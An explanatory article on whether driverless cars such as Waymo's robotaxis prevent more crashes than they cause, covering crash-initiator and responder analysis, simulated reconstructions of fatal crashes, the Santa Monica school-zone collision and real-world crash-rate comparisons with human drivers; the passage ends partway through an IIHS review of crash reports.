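# Do self-driving cars prevent more crashes than they cause?

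## What exactly is being weighed?

A self-driving car is a car that can drive with nobody steering, braking or watching the road. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system. The best-known self-driving cars are robotaxis. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in cities such as Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

The safety argument for self-driving cars is that nearly all crashes involve a human mistake, and a computer never drives drunk or looks at a phone. But computers also make mistakes, including some that a careful person would not make. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a large difference, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how Waymo calculated it.

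Regulators have already had to pick a standard. UN News (2026) reported in June that new global rules require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver, with support from the United States, China, the European Union and Japan, among others. That is a higher standard than the average of everyone on the road, which includes drunk drivers.

### Who is driving, and where

People use "self-driving" for cars with very different amounts of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) describes these levels in plain language. The order, issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes to the agency.

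At Level 1 the car can help with steering or speed, but not both at once. At Level 2 it can do both, but the driver must still pay full attention. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in some circumstances, while a person stays ready to take over on request. At Level 4 it does all the driving in certain circumstances and needs nobody on standby. Level 5 would do all the driving in all circumstances. NHTSA's legal definition of an automated driving system covers Levels 3 to 5, but the argument over whether self-driving cars are safer is mostly about the driverless taxis on public roads, which are Level 4.

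Level 2 is supervised driver assistance. Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a well-known example, steers and brakes, but the human has to watch the road and stays responsible. When a car like that avoids a crash, the software may have prevented it, or the driver may have by taking over, and you can't tell which from a crash total.

The technical name for "all the driving" is the dynamic driving task. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) describes it as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, which excludes strategic choices such as where to go. Avoiding crashes is part of the task, and for Levels 3 to 5, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) treats it as part of the system's function. So when another driver drives badly and a Level 4 car fails to get out of the way, its maker can fairly point out that the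 other driver created the danger. But the car still did part of its job badly if it had the time and room to avoid the crash.

The "certain circumstances" of Level 4 are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system may drive, known as its operating domain. The domain's limits determine which crashes the system could prevent. In *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo worked out what a typical urban ride-hailing domain would cover. They took US crashes from 2016 to 2020 and kept those in urban areas, on roads with speed limits up to about 45 mph, without snow, ice or heavy fog. That left 41% of the minor crashes but only 22% of the fatal ones, so even a flawless system confined to that domain could not prevent most road deaths.

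### Who starts a crash

Suppose a driver runs a red light and cuts across a car entering the junction on green. The driver who ran the light is the initiator, the road user whose unexpected action starts the conflict. The driver with the green light is the responder, who now has to brake or swerve. If the responder avoids a collision, there is usually no record that anything happened. If not, both cars go into the crash statistics, even though the responder had done nothing wrong up to that point.

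The terms come from Kusano and colleagues. An action is surprising if it departs from how traffic normally behaves in that spot, whether or not anyone there felt surprised. Doing nothing can also count, as when a driver continues straight from a turn-only lane. The initiator is not always legally at fault. If a driver brakes hard for a child in the road and a tailgater hits the car from behind, the braking driver is the initiator of that second conflict, but the law would usually blame the tailgater.

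Roles can also change within seconds. One car pulls out at a junction, a second brakes for it, and a third has to brake behind the second. The second driver is the responder to the first car and may be the initiator for the third. A deer that jumps into the road is also an initiator, although the term "road user" fits it poorly.

A responder can fail by reacting late, wrongly or not at all, so many crashes require a failure on each side. Among US crashes with pedestrians crossing the road, police attributed 26% of the minor ones and 10% of the fatal ones to the driver failing to yield, and Kusano and colleagues treat the car as the responder in the rest. Police reports are written after the crash, and pedestrians who died could not give their account, so the 10% figure may understate how often drivers initiated fatal crashes. Still, much of the danger that cars pose to pedestrians seems to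 come from how drivers respond.

### Three parts, not two

Asking whether self-driving cars prevent more crashes than they cause makes it sound as if there are two piles to compare. There are three:

- crashes that someone or something else starts, and that the system avoids where a human driver would not have;
- ordinary human errors that the system does not make, such as falling asleep or driving drunk;
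- new errors, which the system makes and a careful human driver would not.

The line between ordinary and new errors is blurry. Kusano and colleagues give the example of an automated system that brakes late because it is slow to recognize an object. From the outside, this looks just like a distracted driver braking late, but the cause is different. People can disagree about which category such a crash belongs in, but their choice doesn't change the total number of crashes.

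The total is a simple sum. Write *h* for human drivers and *a* for the automated system, and let every term be a number of crashes per million miles:

human rate = h(started) + h(started by others)

system rate = a(started, including new kinds of error) + a(started by others)

The system is ahead when its sum is lower. Subtracting one line from the other, and splitting the system's own errors into ordinary and new, gives the three parts:

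gain = [h(started by others) − a(started by others)] + [h(started) − a(started, ordinary)] − a(started, new)

The brackets need not be positive. The first could be negative if a system reacted more slowly than people do when other drivers cut across it. If a system brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the system started that conflict, so the crash counts among its own errors.

The formula also allows a system to be excellent at avoiding crashes and still do worse overall. The numbers below are invented. The last row counts each serious crash as 20 minor ones.

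| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by others | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Started by the car, ordinary errors | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Started by the car, new errors | 0 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **4.0** | **4.2** | **2.5** |
| Serious crashes within the total | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Total weighted by severity** | **7.8** | **6.1** | **8.2** |

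Both systems avoid nine in ten of the crashes that a human driver would have had because of other people's mistakes. System X still crashes more often than human drivers because it keeps making a mistake of its own, such as clipping bollards at walking pace. Few of those crashes hurt anyone, so System X does better than human drivers when crashes are weighted by severity. System Y crashes far less often than human drivers, but its occasional mistakes tend to happen at high speed, so it does worse than they do when crashes are weighted by severity.

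The weight of 20 is arbitrary, and the answer depends on it. System Y beats the human drivers only if the weight is below 16. One way to choose a weight is by the cost of crashes. *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions*, a US government study by Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau, valued crashes by how many people were hurt and how badly, and reported that total alongside separate counts of all crashes and of fatal ones. Sweden's road authority made a blunter choice in the 1990s, when it stopped using crashes as its main target and focused on reducing deaths and severe injuries, according to *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank. By that standard, only the serious crashes in the table matter much, and System X is twice as good as the human drivers.

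### Counting cars, not crashes

All these rates have to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Waymo explains why with two human-driven cars that each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That makes half a crash per 100 miles driven, yet each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. An automated car that goes 100 miles and collides with someone outside its fleet has also had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing that with the half a crash would make the automated car seem twice as dangerous as a human driver, when both crashed at the same rate.

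The right measure is the crash involvement rate, the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles. In 2022 the United States had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes, which involved 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Official summaries often list only the number of crashes, so it is easy to compare an automated fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile. That mistake makes the fleet look nearly 1.8 times as bad as a fair comparison would.

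Counting injured people per mile has a different flaw. As a fleet grows, two of its cars will more often be in the same crash. Each person injured in that crash is counted once, but the fleet's total includes the miles driven by both cars, so the injury rate falls even if the cars drive no better.

Involvement rates also explain why the invented human drivers have 2.0 in both of their rows. If every crash were between two human-driven cars, each would have one initiator and one responder, so the two human rates would be equal. Under that assumption, a car that never started a crash but was no better than a person at avoiding crashes that others started would still have half the human involvement rate. On real roads the two human rates can differ, because a driver who slides into a tree adds only to the started column, and a pedestrian who steps out without looking adds only to the other one.

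### The "90% human error" claim

Much of the hope that automation would end most crashes goes back to a single survey. From 2005 to 2007, NHTSA had investigators examine crashes at the scene, and it used a sample of 5,470 to estimate national totals. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), the investigators assigned the "critical reason" to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in another 2%. The drivers' errors were mostly failures to notice something (41%) and bad decisions such as going too fast (33%), followed by poor control of the car (11%) and sleep and similar lapses (7%). Yanagisawa and colleagues noted that many presentations and articles then used a figure of 93%, from the same survey, as a first estimate of the share of crashes that automated vehicles could address.

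The survey doesn't support that conclusion. A critical reason is usually the last failure in a chain of events, and NHTSA states that it is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Investigators also normally assigned only one critical reason per crash, however many drivers were involved. The crashes involved an estimated 3,945,000 drivers, and investigators assigned the critical reason to 2,046,000 of them, about 52%. The rest may not have driven well, but investigators attributed the last failure in their crashes to someone or something else. Replacing one of these drivers with a computer that never errs would not have removed that failure, so the computer would have had to react to it in time to avoid the crash.

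The International Transport Forum called the promised 90% cut in deaths "untested". It also objected that investigators may blame a driver for an error that a confusing junction made more likely. Investigators' findings vary widely, with estimates of the share of crashes involving fatigue running from under 5% to nearly 40%. Pedestrians and cyclists make some of the human errors, and automating cars won't stop them from making those errors. The forum still thought that casualties would probably fall, but it objected that the 94% figure measures how often people fail and gives no information on how often the machines will.

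Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, estimated how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent almost automatically. For *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), they used crash files from the same survey and imagined that every car on the road was self-driving. They assumed that the cars had perfect sensors and never got drunk, ill or sleepy, but otherwise took the same risks as people. Only about a third of crashes would go away, according to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020): 23% that came purely from failing to perceive something, and 10% that involved an incapacitated driver.

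The assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low, since real sensors are imperfect and real systems need not copy human habits. Whether the other two-thirds of crashes are prevented depends on how engineers make the car behave, for example whether it slows down more than a person would where there are many pedestrians. Decisions such as speeding or making an illegal maneuver contributed to about 40% of the crashes in the sample, and seeing the road better would not change those decisions.

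## How does a driverless car avoid a crash that someone else starts?

A driverless car responds to other people's mistakes roughly as a good driver does. It detects the other road user, predicts where they might go, slows down if the situation looks risky, and brakes or swerves if that fails. Its sensors cover every direction at once, and it can brake without the delay of moving a foot between pedals. But it still has limited time and space to react, and these depend on how fast it was going when the other person made the mistake.

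### From detecting to braking

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. These sensors can monitor the road ahead and the traffic behind at the same time, whereas a human driver who checks a mirror briefly stops watching the road ahead. But the sensors have a limited range and can't see through a parked van, and the software needs a little time to determine reliably what they have detected.

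The car next predicts what other road users will do. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that Waymo uses both "fast-thinking" and "slow-thinking" AI for this. The car can't prepare for everything that is physically possible. Any car in the next lane could swerve, and a driver who always prepared for that could never overtake.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated human driver that considers many paths another car could take, but gives more weight to paths that follow the rules of the road. If the other car breaks a rule, for example by drifting over the center line, the simulated driver stops assuming that it will follow the rules. An automated system needs a similar compromise, because it will react late if it relies too much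 on other drivers following the rules and brake unnecessarily if it relies on this too little.

A driverless car's response depends on how early the warning comes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) separates conflict avoidance, which is ordinary defensive driving, from collision avoidance, which is an emergency maneuver. The paper counts a maneuver as collision avoidance if the car brakes harder than 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) or turns faster than 8.3 degrees per second. Suppose a car starts to inch out of a side road. If the approaching driverless car slows a little at that point, it may need only gentle braking when the other driver pulls out, whereas it may need an emergency stop if it keeps its speed.

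In an emergency the car can brake, steer or do both. Steering works only if there is clear space to move into, and it can lead to a crash. For example, swerving to pass behind a crossing car fails if that car stops halfway across.

### What a second is worth

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. It travels at full speed until the brakes come on, and then it slows down:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

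At 25 mph, a car travels 11.2 meters per second. The table is based on braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The reaction times are illustrative and don't describe any particular car or person.

| Speed | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 14.5 m |
| 25 mph | 1.5 s | 16.8 m | 25.7 m |
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | 3.8 m | 7.9 m |
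| 17 mph | 1.5 s | 11.4 m | 15.5 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 15 meters ahead of a car doing 25 mph, a driver who reacts quickly stops just in time, but one who reacts slowly hits the pedestrian at 25 mph because the car covers the 15 meters before the brakes come on.

Lower speed can make up for slow reactions. The slow-reacting driver at 17 mph stops in 15.5 meters, only slightly farther than the quick-reacting driver needs at 25 mph. So a car that reacts very quickly can still be worse at avoiding crashes than a person who saw a reason to slow down.

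### Replaying fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are too rare for a company to test its cars by waiting for them to happen. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, instead simulated what would have happened in past fatal crashes if Waymo's system had been driving.

Waymo's researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where the company already ran driverless taxis. They dropped crashes with missing records, crashes on roads that Waymo's maps or speed limits ruled out, and vehicles too unlike a Waymo, such as motorcycles and heavy trucks. That left 72 crashes. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know that Waymo was the customer, worked out how the vehicles had moved.

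The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's system. Some crashes involved two suitable vehicles, so the 72 crashes gave 91 simulations. Waymo's system was the initiator in 52 of them and the responder in 39.

If the original driver was going 20 mph over the limit, a simulated Waymo that obeyed the limit would reach the junction later and might avoid the crash by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the Waymo, driving normally, would collide with the other vehicle unless it reacted. They also modeled the range, blind spots and delays of its sensors, ran every case five times and kept the worst result.

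When Waymo's system took the place of the driver who started each crash, it avoided all 52 without an emergency maneuver. It didn't run red lights, fail to yield or drift out of its lane, as the original drivers had. This is good evidence that the system avoids some common human errors, but human crashes can't reveal errors that only a computer would make.

The driverless car avoided 32 of the 39 crashes that someone else started (82%), made four less severe (10%) and left three unchanged (8%). In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit it from behind. It avoided all ten crashes that a pedestrian started. In one of the two head-on cases, it braked and let the oncoming car pass in front, and in the other it moved right within its lane.

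In all four crashes that became less severe, someone turned left across the driverless car's path at the last moment. In the crash with the best result, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to under 1%. In the one with the worst result, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the estimated risk from 48% to 37%.

Of the 32 crashes that the system avoided as the responder, 20 required no emergency maneuver, so fast reflexes explain only part of its success. The original drivers may have been distracted, in which case an ordinary early response would have been enough to avoid the crash. Scanlon and colleagues also suggest that the reconstructions could explain the result, because they may be inaccurate and they mostly leave out surrounding traffic that could have blocked the view.

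A bigger problem with using the 82% to compare the software with people is that every human in the sample had been in a fatal crash, so the human score had to be zero. The sample leaves out close calls in which a person braked in time, and the software might have crashed in some of those.

The other road users in the simulations also never reacted. Scanlon and colleagues call this assumption conservative because real drivers often brake or swerve before an impact, though a real driver could also swerve the wrong way. The sample is narrow because all the crashes happened in one suburb, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and none was recorded on a wet road. The software dated from February 2021, so the results don't measure how today's cars perform.

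### A human who always pays attention

Some of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were drunk or otherwise impaired. To set a harder test, Waymo built a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober human who is always looking at the danger, which no real person can match because everyone looks away sometimes.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues that Waymo released in 2022, explains how the model sets its reaction time. People respond faster when a threat develops suddenly, but simpler models give every driver a fixed delay, such as one second. It's also often unclear when that delay should begin, for example when the car ahead starts to brake gently.

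In the NIEON model, a driver starts with an expectation, such as "that car will keep moving", and evidence against it builds up until the driver reacts. Analysts studied recordings of real crashes and near-crashes and marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when it was complete. The time between these points, called the ramp-up time, is short for a sudden threat and long for a gradual one. A statistical model uses it to predict when the driver will respond.

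After that, the model brakes as a person would in an emergency, taking a bit over a quarter of a second to reach a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s². It can also swerve while braking, within limits based on human near-crashes and on how sharply the vehicle can turn.

The researchers ran NIEON in the 16 responder cases where Waymo's system had needed to make an emergency maneuver. Waymo's system avoided 12 of these crashes and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo's system cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON cut it by 84%.

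Waymo's system and NIEON both avoided all seven pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes. Their results differed only when a vehicle turned left across their path. NIEON crashed in six of those cases, and in three of them it hadn't begun to brake or swerve before the impact. Waymo's system crashed in four of the six and had a lower injury risk in every one, mainly because it reacted earlier.

A difference of two crashes is too small to establish how much better the system is. NIEON's 84% may be more striking, because it suggests that most of the benefit in these emergencies comes from paying attention, and that reacting faster than a person adds less. Attention still matters in real traffic because a computer, unlike a person, can pay attention all the time.

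But NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, at whatever speed the Waymo was already driving. The comparison therefore measures how well each driver responds once trouble starts, not whether a careful person would have been going slower. This mattered in one of the 16 cases. The original driver had been going slightly below the speed limit, while NIEON started at the Waymo's speed, which was exactly at the limit, and had a slightly more dangerous crash than the human did.

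Waymo has also used NIEON outside this study. Waymo (2022) reported comparing its system with the model in virtual, test-track and real-world scenarios before removing human drivers in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and again for new software releases. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) formally published the Chandler comparison only in April 2026, through SAE International, with the same figures as in 2022.

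*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study from Nuro, another company that develops automated driving. It reconstructed more than 300 collisions and near-collisions from dashboard cameras and a large recorded study of everyday driving, then put Nuro's system in place of the responding drivers. The system had about a quarter as many collisions as the drivers did. Because the sample included near-collisions, in which the drivers had avoided a crash, the system could also have done worse than they did.

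Nuro's researchers estimated the chance of each outcome of a conflict, such as 20% for an injury, 30% for damage only and 50% for no collision, rather than recording the conflict as a crash or a miss. Adding up the chances of a crash across conflicts gives an expected number of crashes, and by that measure the system cut the risk by 62%. When Nuro's system started a conflict, the researchers modeled how a human in the other vehicle might respond, which addresses one weakness of replaying the other party's movements. The study is still a company's simulation of its own software, but it makes the advantage seem less likely to be specific to Chandler.

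### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo presented the crash as an example of its system's quick reactions, while critics argued that the car shouldn't have needed to react so quickly.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the collision in a preliminary account published in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo, then crossed quickly between that vehicle and a large SUV in front of it.

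The Waymo was going 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA describes the SUV as one of the double-parked vehicles, but the NTSB places it in the queue.

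Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo claims that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. It attributes that number to a "peer-reviewed model" that it doesn't name.

The claim is plausible but limited. With the 7 m/s² braking used above, a driver who started braking about 0.3 seconds later would hit her at 14 mph rather than 6 mph. But "the same situation" seems to include driving at 17 mph, as it would with NIEON.

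Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to that starting point. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adapting to the chaos of school drop-off or by taking another route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he makes the general point that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing if the surroundings gave a careful driver reason to expect trouble.

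By a rough calculation, driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, and 17² − 6² is about 16², so the braking that slowed the Waymo from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car going just under 16 mph. If the Waymo had still been going at the school zone's 15 mph when it braked, it would have stopped just before the point where it hit her. A person who reacted 0.3 seconds later would have needed to be going about 13 or 14 mph to stop in time.

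This assumes steady braking, and the reported speeds are approximate. The girl was also moving, so a slower car would have met her at a slightly different point on her path. Still, a car going a few miles per hour slower could plausibly have missed her.

It's unclear whether an ordinary careful driver would have gone that slowly. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymos obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. He may well be right about typical drivers, but Koopman's comparison is with a careful driver, and Waymo's 14 mph figure doesn't address that comparison. Data on how fast attentive parents and local drivers pass those queues at drop-off time would help.

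Axios reported that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now heads a robotics center at George Mason University, asked Waymo for video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she appeared. The NTSB account, which draws on footage from the school and the car, provides some of this information. It confirms that the car approached at 17 mph and braked, but doesn't include the impact speed.

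The federal investigations have neither confirmed Waymo's estimate of what a human driver would have done nor found that 17 mph was too fast. NHTSA opened its investigation on January 28 to examine whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school, including how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones. The NTSB is seeking the probable cause but had not publicly given one as of September 2026.

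In June 2026 Waymo announced ReD, a newer reference driver that might eventually help with such disputes. According to Waymo (2026), the model can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, as well as one who brakes after the conflict begins. Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology developed ReD together and published the work in *Nature Communications* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026).

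ReD still assumes that surprise builds up until the driver acts, but it simulates more of what happens before and after. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's approach from how quickly it grows in the field of view, so the driver can miss a small change in a distant vehicle's speed. The driver continually compares the current plan with what seems likely to happen. When enough surprise has built up, the driver makes a new plan, weighing progress and smooth driving against the risk and severity of a crash. The model also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

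Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three kinds of emergency: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car failing to yield at a junction. They tuned the model by hand on the first two, then ran it with the same settings on the third, and it reproduced human responses closely.

That is a better check than testing a model only on the data used to tune it. But all three scenarios begin with another vehicle doing something surprising, so they don't test how much a careful driver slows beside a line of cars outside a school. Waymo's announcement also doesn't include a score for its own cars against ReD.

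### Crashes that no responder can avoid

In one of the three unchanged Chandler crashes, the replaced car was stopped at a red light when another vehicle hit it from behind. A quicker computer wouldn't have helped, because the car was already stopped and had little chance of getting out of the way. This example doesn't show how many rear-end crashes are like it.

In Miami Beach in July 2026, a Waymo slowed to a stop as a parked car pulled out, according to Waymo's crash report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The other car then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries. If the report is accurate, the Waymo had already responded sensibly by stopping.

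A moving car can also have too little time to avoid a crash. If two cars are driving toward each other at 30 mph each and one swerves across the center line when they are 20 meters apart, they will meet in about 0.75 seconds. A system that needs 0.5 seconds to react has about 0.25 seconds left to brake, which would slow the car by about 4 mph at the braking rate used earlier. That might reduce the injuries slightly, but the system can't prevent the crash unless there is a clear space to steer into.

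Two other collisions from the summer of 2026 may belong in this group. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reported Waymo's account of a crash in Los Angeles, in which a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that, according to police in Dallas, a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Whether either Waymo could have avoided the collision depends on how far away it was at the first impact and how fast it was going.

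Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on how far back one looks. A collision can be unavoidable one second before impact but easy to avoid ten seconds before, so people can agree on the facts in Santa Monica and still disagree about the car's driving. Looking further back makes little difference when a car is hit while waiting at a red light. Human drivers get hit this way too, so a fair comparison has to count these crashes for both human drivers and driverless cars.

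## What does the record on real roads show?

Real roads expose self-driving cars to situations beyond the crashes that researchers choose to replay in simulations. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without a human driver to compare their crash record with that of human drivers. Waymo, IIHS, and the reinsurance company Swiss Re (working with Waymo) have each made this comparison. All three found that Waymo's cars did much better, but the advantage ranges from 68% to 95%, depending on what the researchers counted.

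### Waymo's own count

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo (2026) announced the results on September 24.

The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone inside or outside its car was reportedly hurt, even slightly. A crash counts as serious if the police report lists an incapacitating injury or a death. A separate count covers crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off.

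These counts include crashes no matter who was at fault. If a Waymo stops in the road and another car runs into it, Waymo's count includes the crash. The company leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was parked in a proper space, because the police databases used to count human drivers' crashes leave out such vehicles too.

To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same counties, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the human benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 injury crashes per million miles, even if most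 human driving in the county is in the suburbs.

The researchers also adjust for unreported injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the human benchmark by 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

On this basis, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or worse over the same distance. Waymo had 3, or 95% fewer. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 183, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (about 80, compared with about 437).

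Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 58. The count could still rise a little, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time. The count includes deaths, but Waymo hasn't driven far enough to test them separately.

Waymo also breaks the injury crashes down by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
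|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Lateral (such as sideswipes) | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

A secondary crash follows from an earlier collision, as when two cars hit each other and one slides into a third. Waymo sorts crashes into 11 types, and the two missing from the table are backing and head-on crashes. By subtraction, they account for about 35 expected crashes and 16 actual ones.

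Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided. Waymo's cars also had almost no crashes in the single-vehicle row, where a typical case is a person who falls asleep and hits a tree. That row is important because no other driver is there to start those crashes.

Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, so they make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an expected 17%. These figures combine crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead with those in which another car hit the Waymo from behind.

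The airbag data follow a similar pattern. There were 12 intersection crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 241 expected, and no single-vehicle crashes, compared with 54 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 34 compared with 57 expected. Head-on crashes (9 actual, 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19 actual, 30 expected) were also lower, but not by enough to rule out chance.

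The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* when Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles. Intersection crashes had the largest reduction then, and they still do after a nearly fivefold increase in mileage.

Waymo's reported crash reductions have barely changed over the past few releases. At 170 million miles, the company reported 92% fewer serious crashes, 83% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any injury. At 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in that announcement that the consistency of the results across locations helps support the conclusions.

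Each Waymo release includes all the miles from the earlier ones, so the totals would change slowly even if the cars had recently become worse. Subtracting one release from the next gives a better check on recent performance. In the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo added between March and June 2026, its cars had about 28 injury crashes, compared with about 160 expected for human drivers. That is still a reduction of a little over 80%, although rounding in the published numbers makes it approximate.

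*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This doesn't require mileage data, so the paper can cover every company that files crash reports. If one type of crash falls by more than crashes in general, it becomes a smaller share of the total. In Waymo's data, for example, intersection crashes make up 39% of the expected injury crashes but only 8% of the actual ones. The paper's results agree in direction with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But this method can't establish whether driverless cars crash less overall, because a company could have the same mix as Waymo and ten times as many crashes per mile.

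### Reading the crash reports by hand

Waymo has an interest in the result of its own analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out a separate one for IIHS, *Rise of the machines*. They relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions, but decided for themselves which crashes to count.

During the period Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to report almost any contact, including crashes that few human drivers would tell the police about. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The companies' crash counts therefore couldn't be compared directly with police counts for human drivers. Waymo adjusts for unreported injury crashes by scaling up the human count. Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the automated vehicles' count. They read every report and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police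 if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with Level 4 vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't crashes. They also dropped two that lacked a description, which left 736.

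At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any still in dispute. They always classed a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the researchers judged that the police would probably never have heard about the crash. They classed 80 crashes as reportable, 79 as maybe reportable and 577 as not reportable. They then counted every "maybe" as reportable, which made the automated vehicles look worse.

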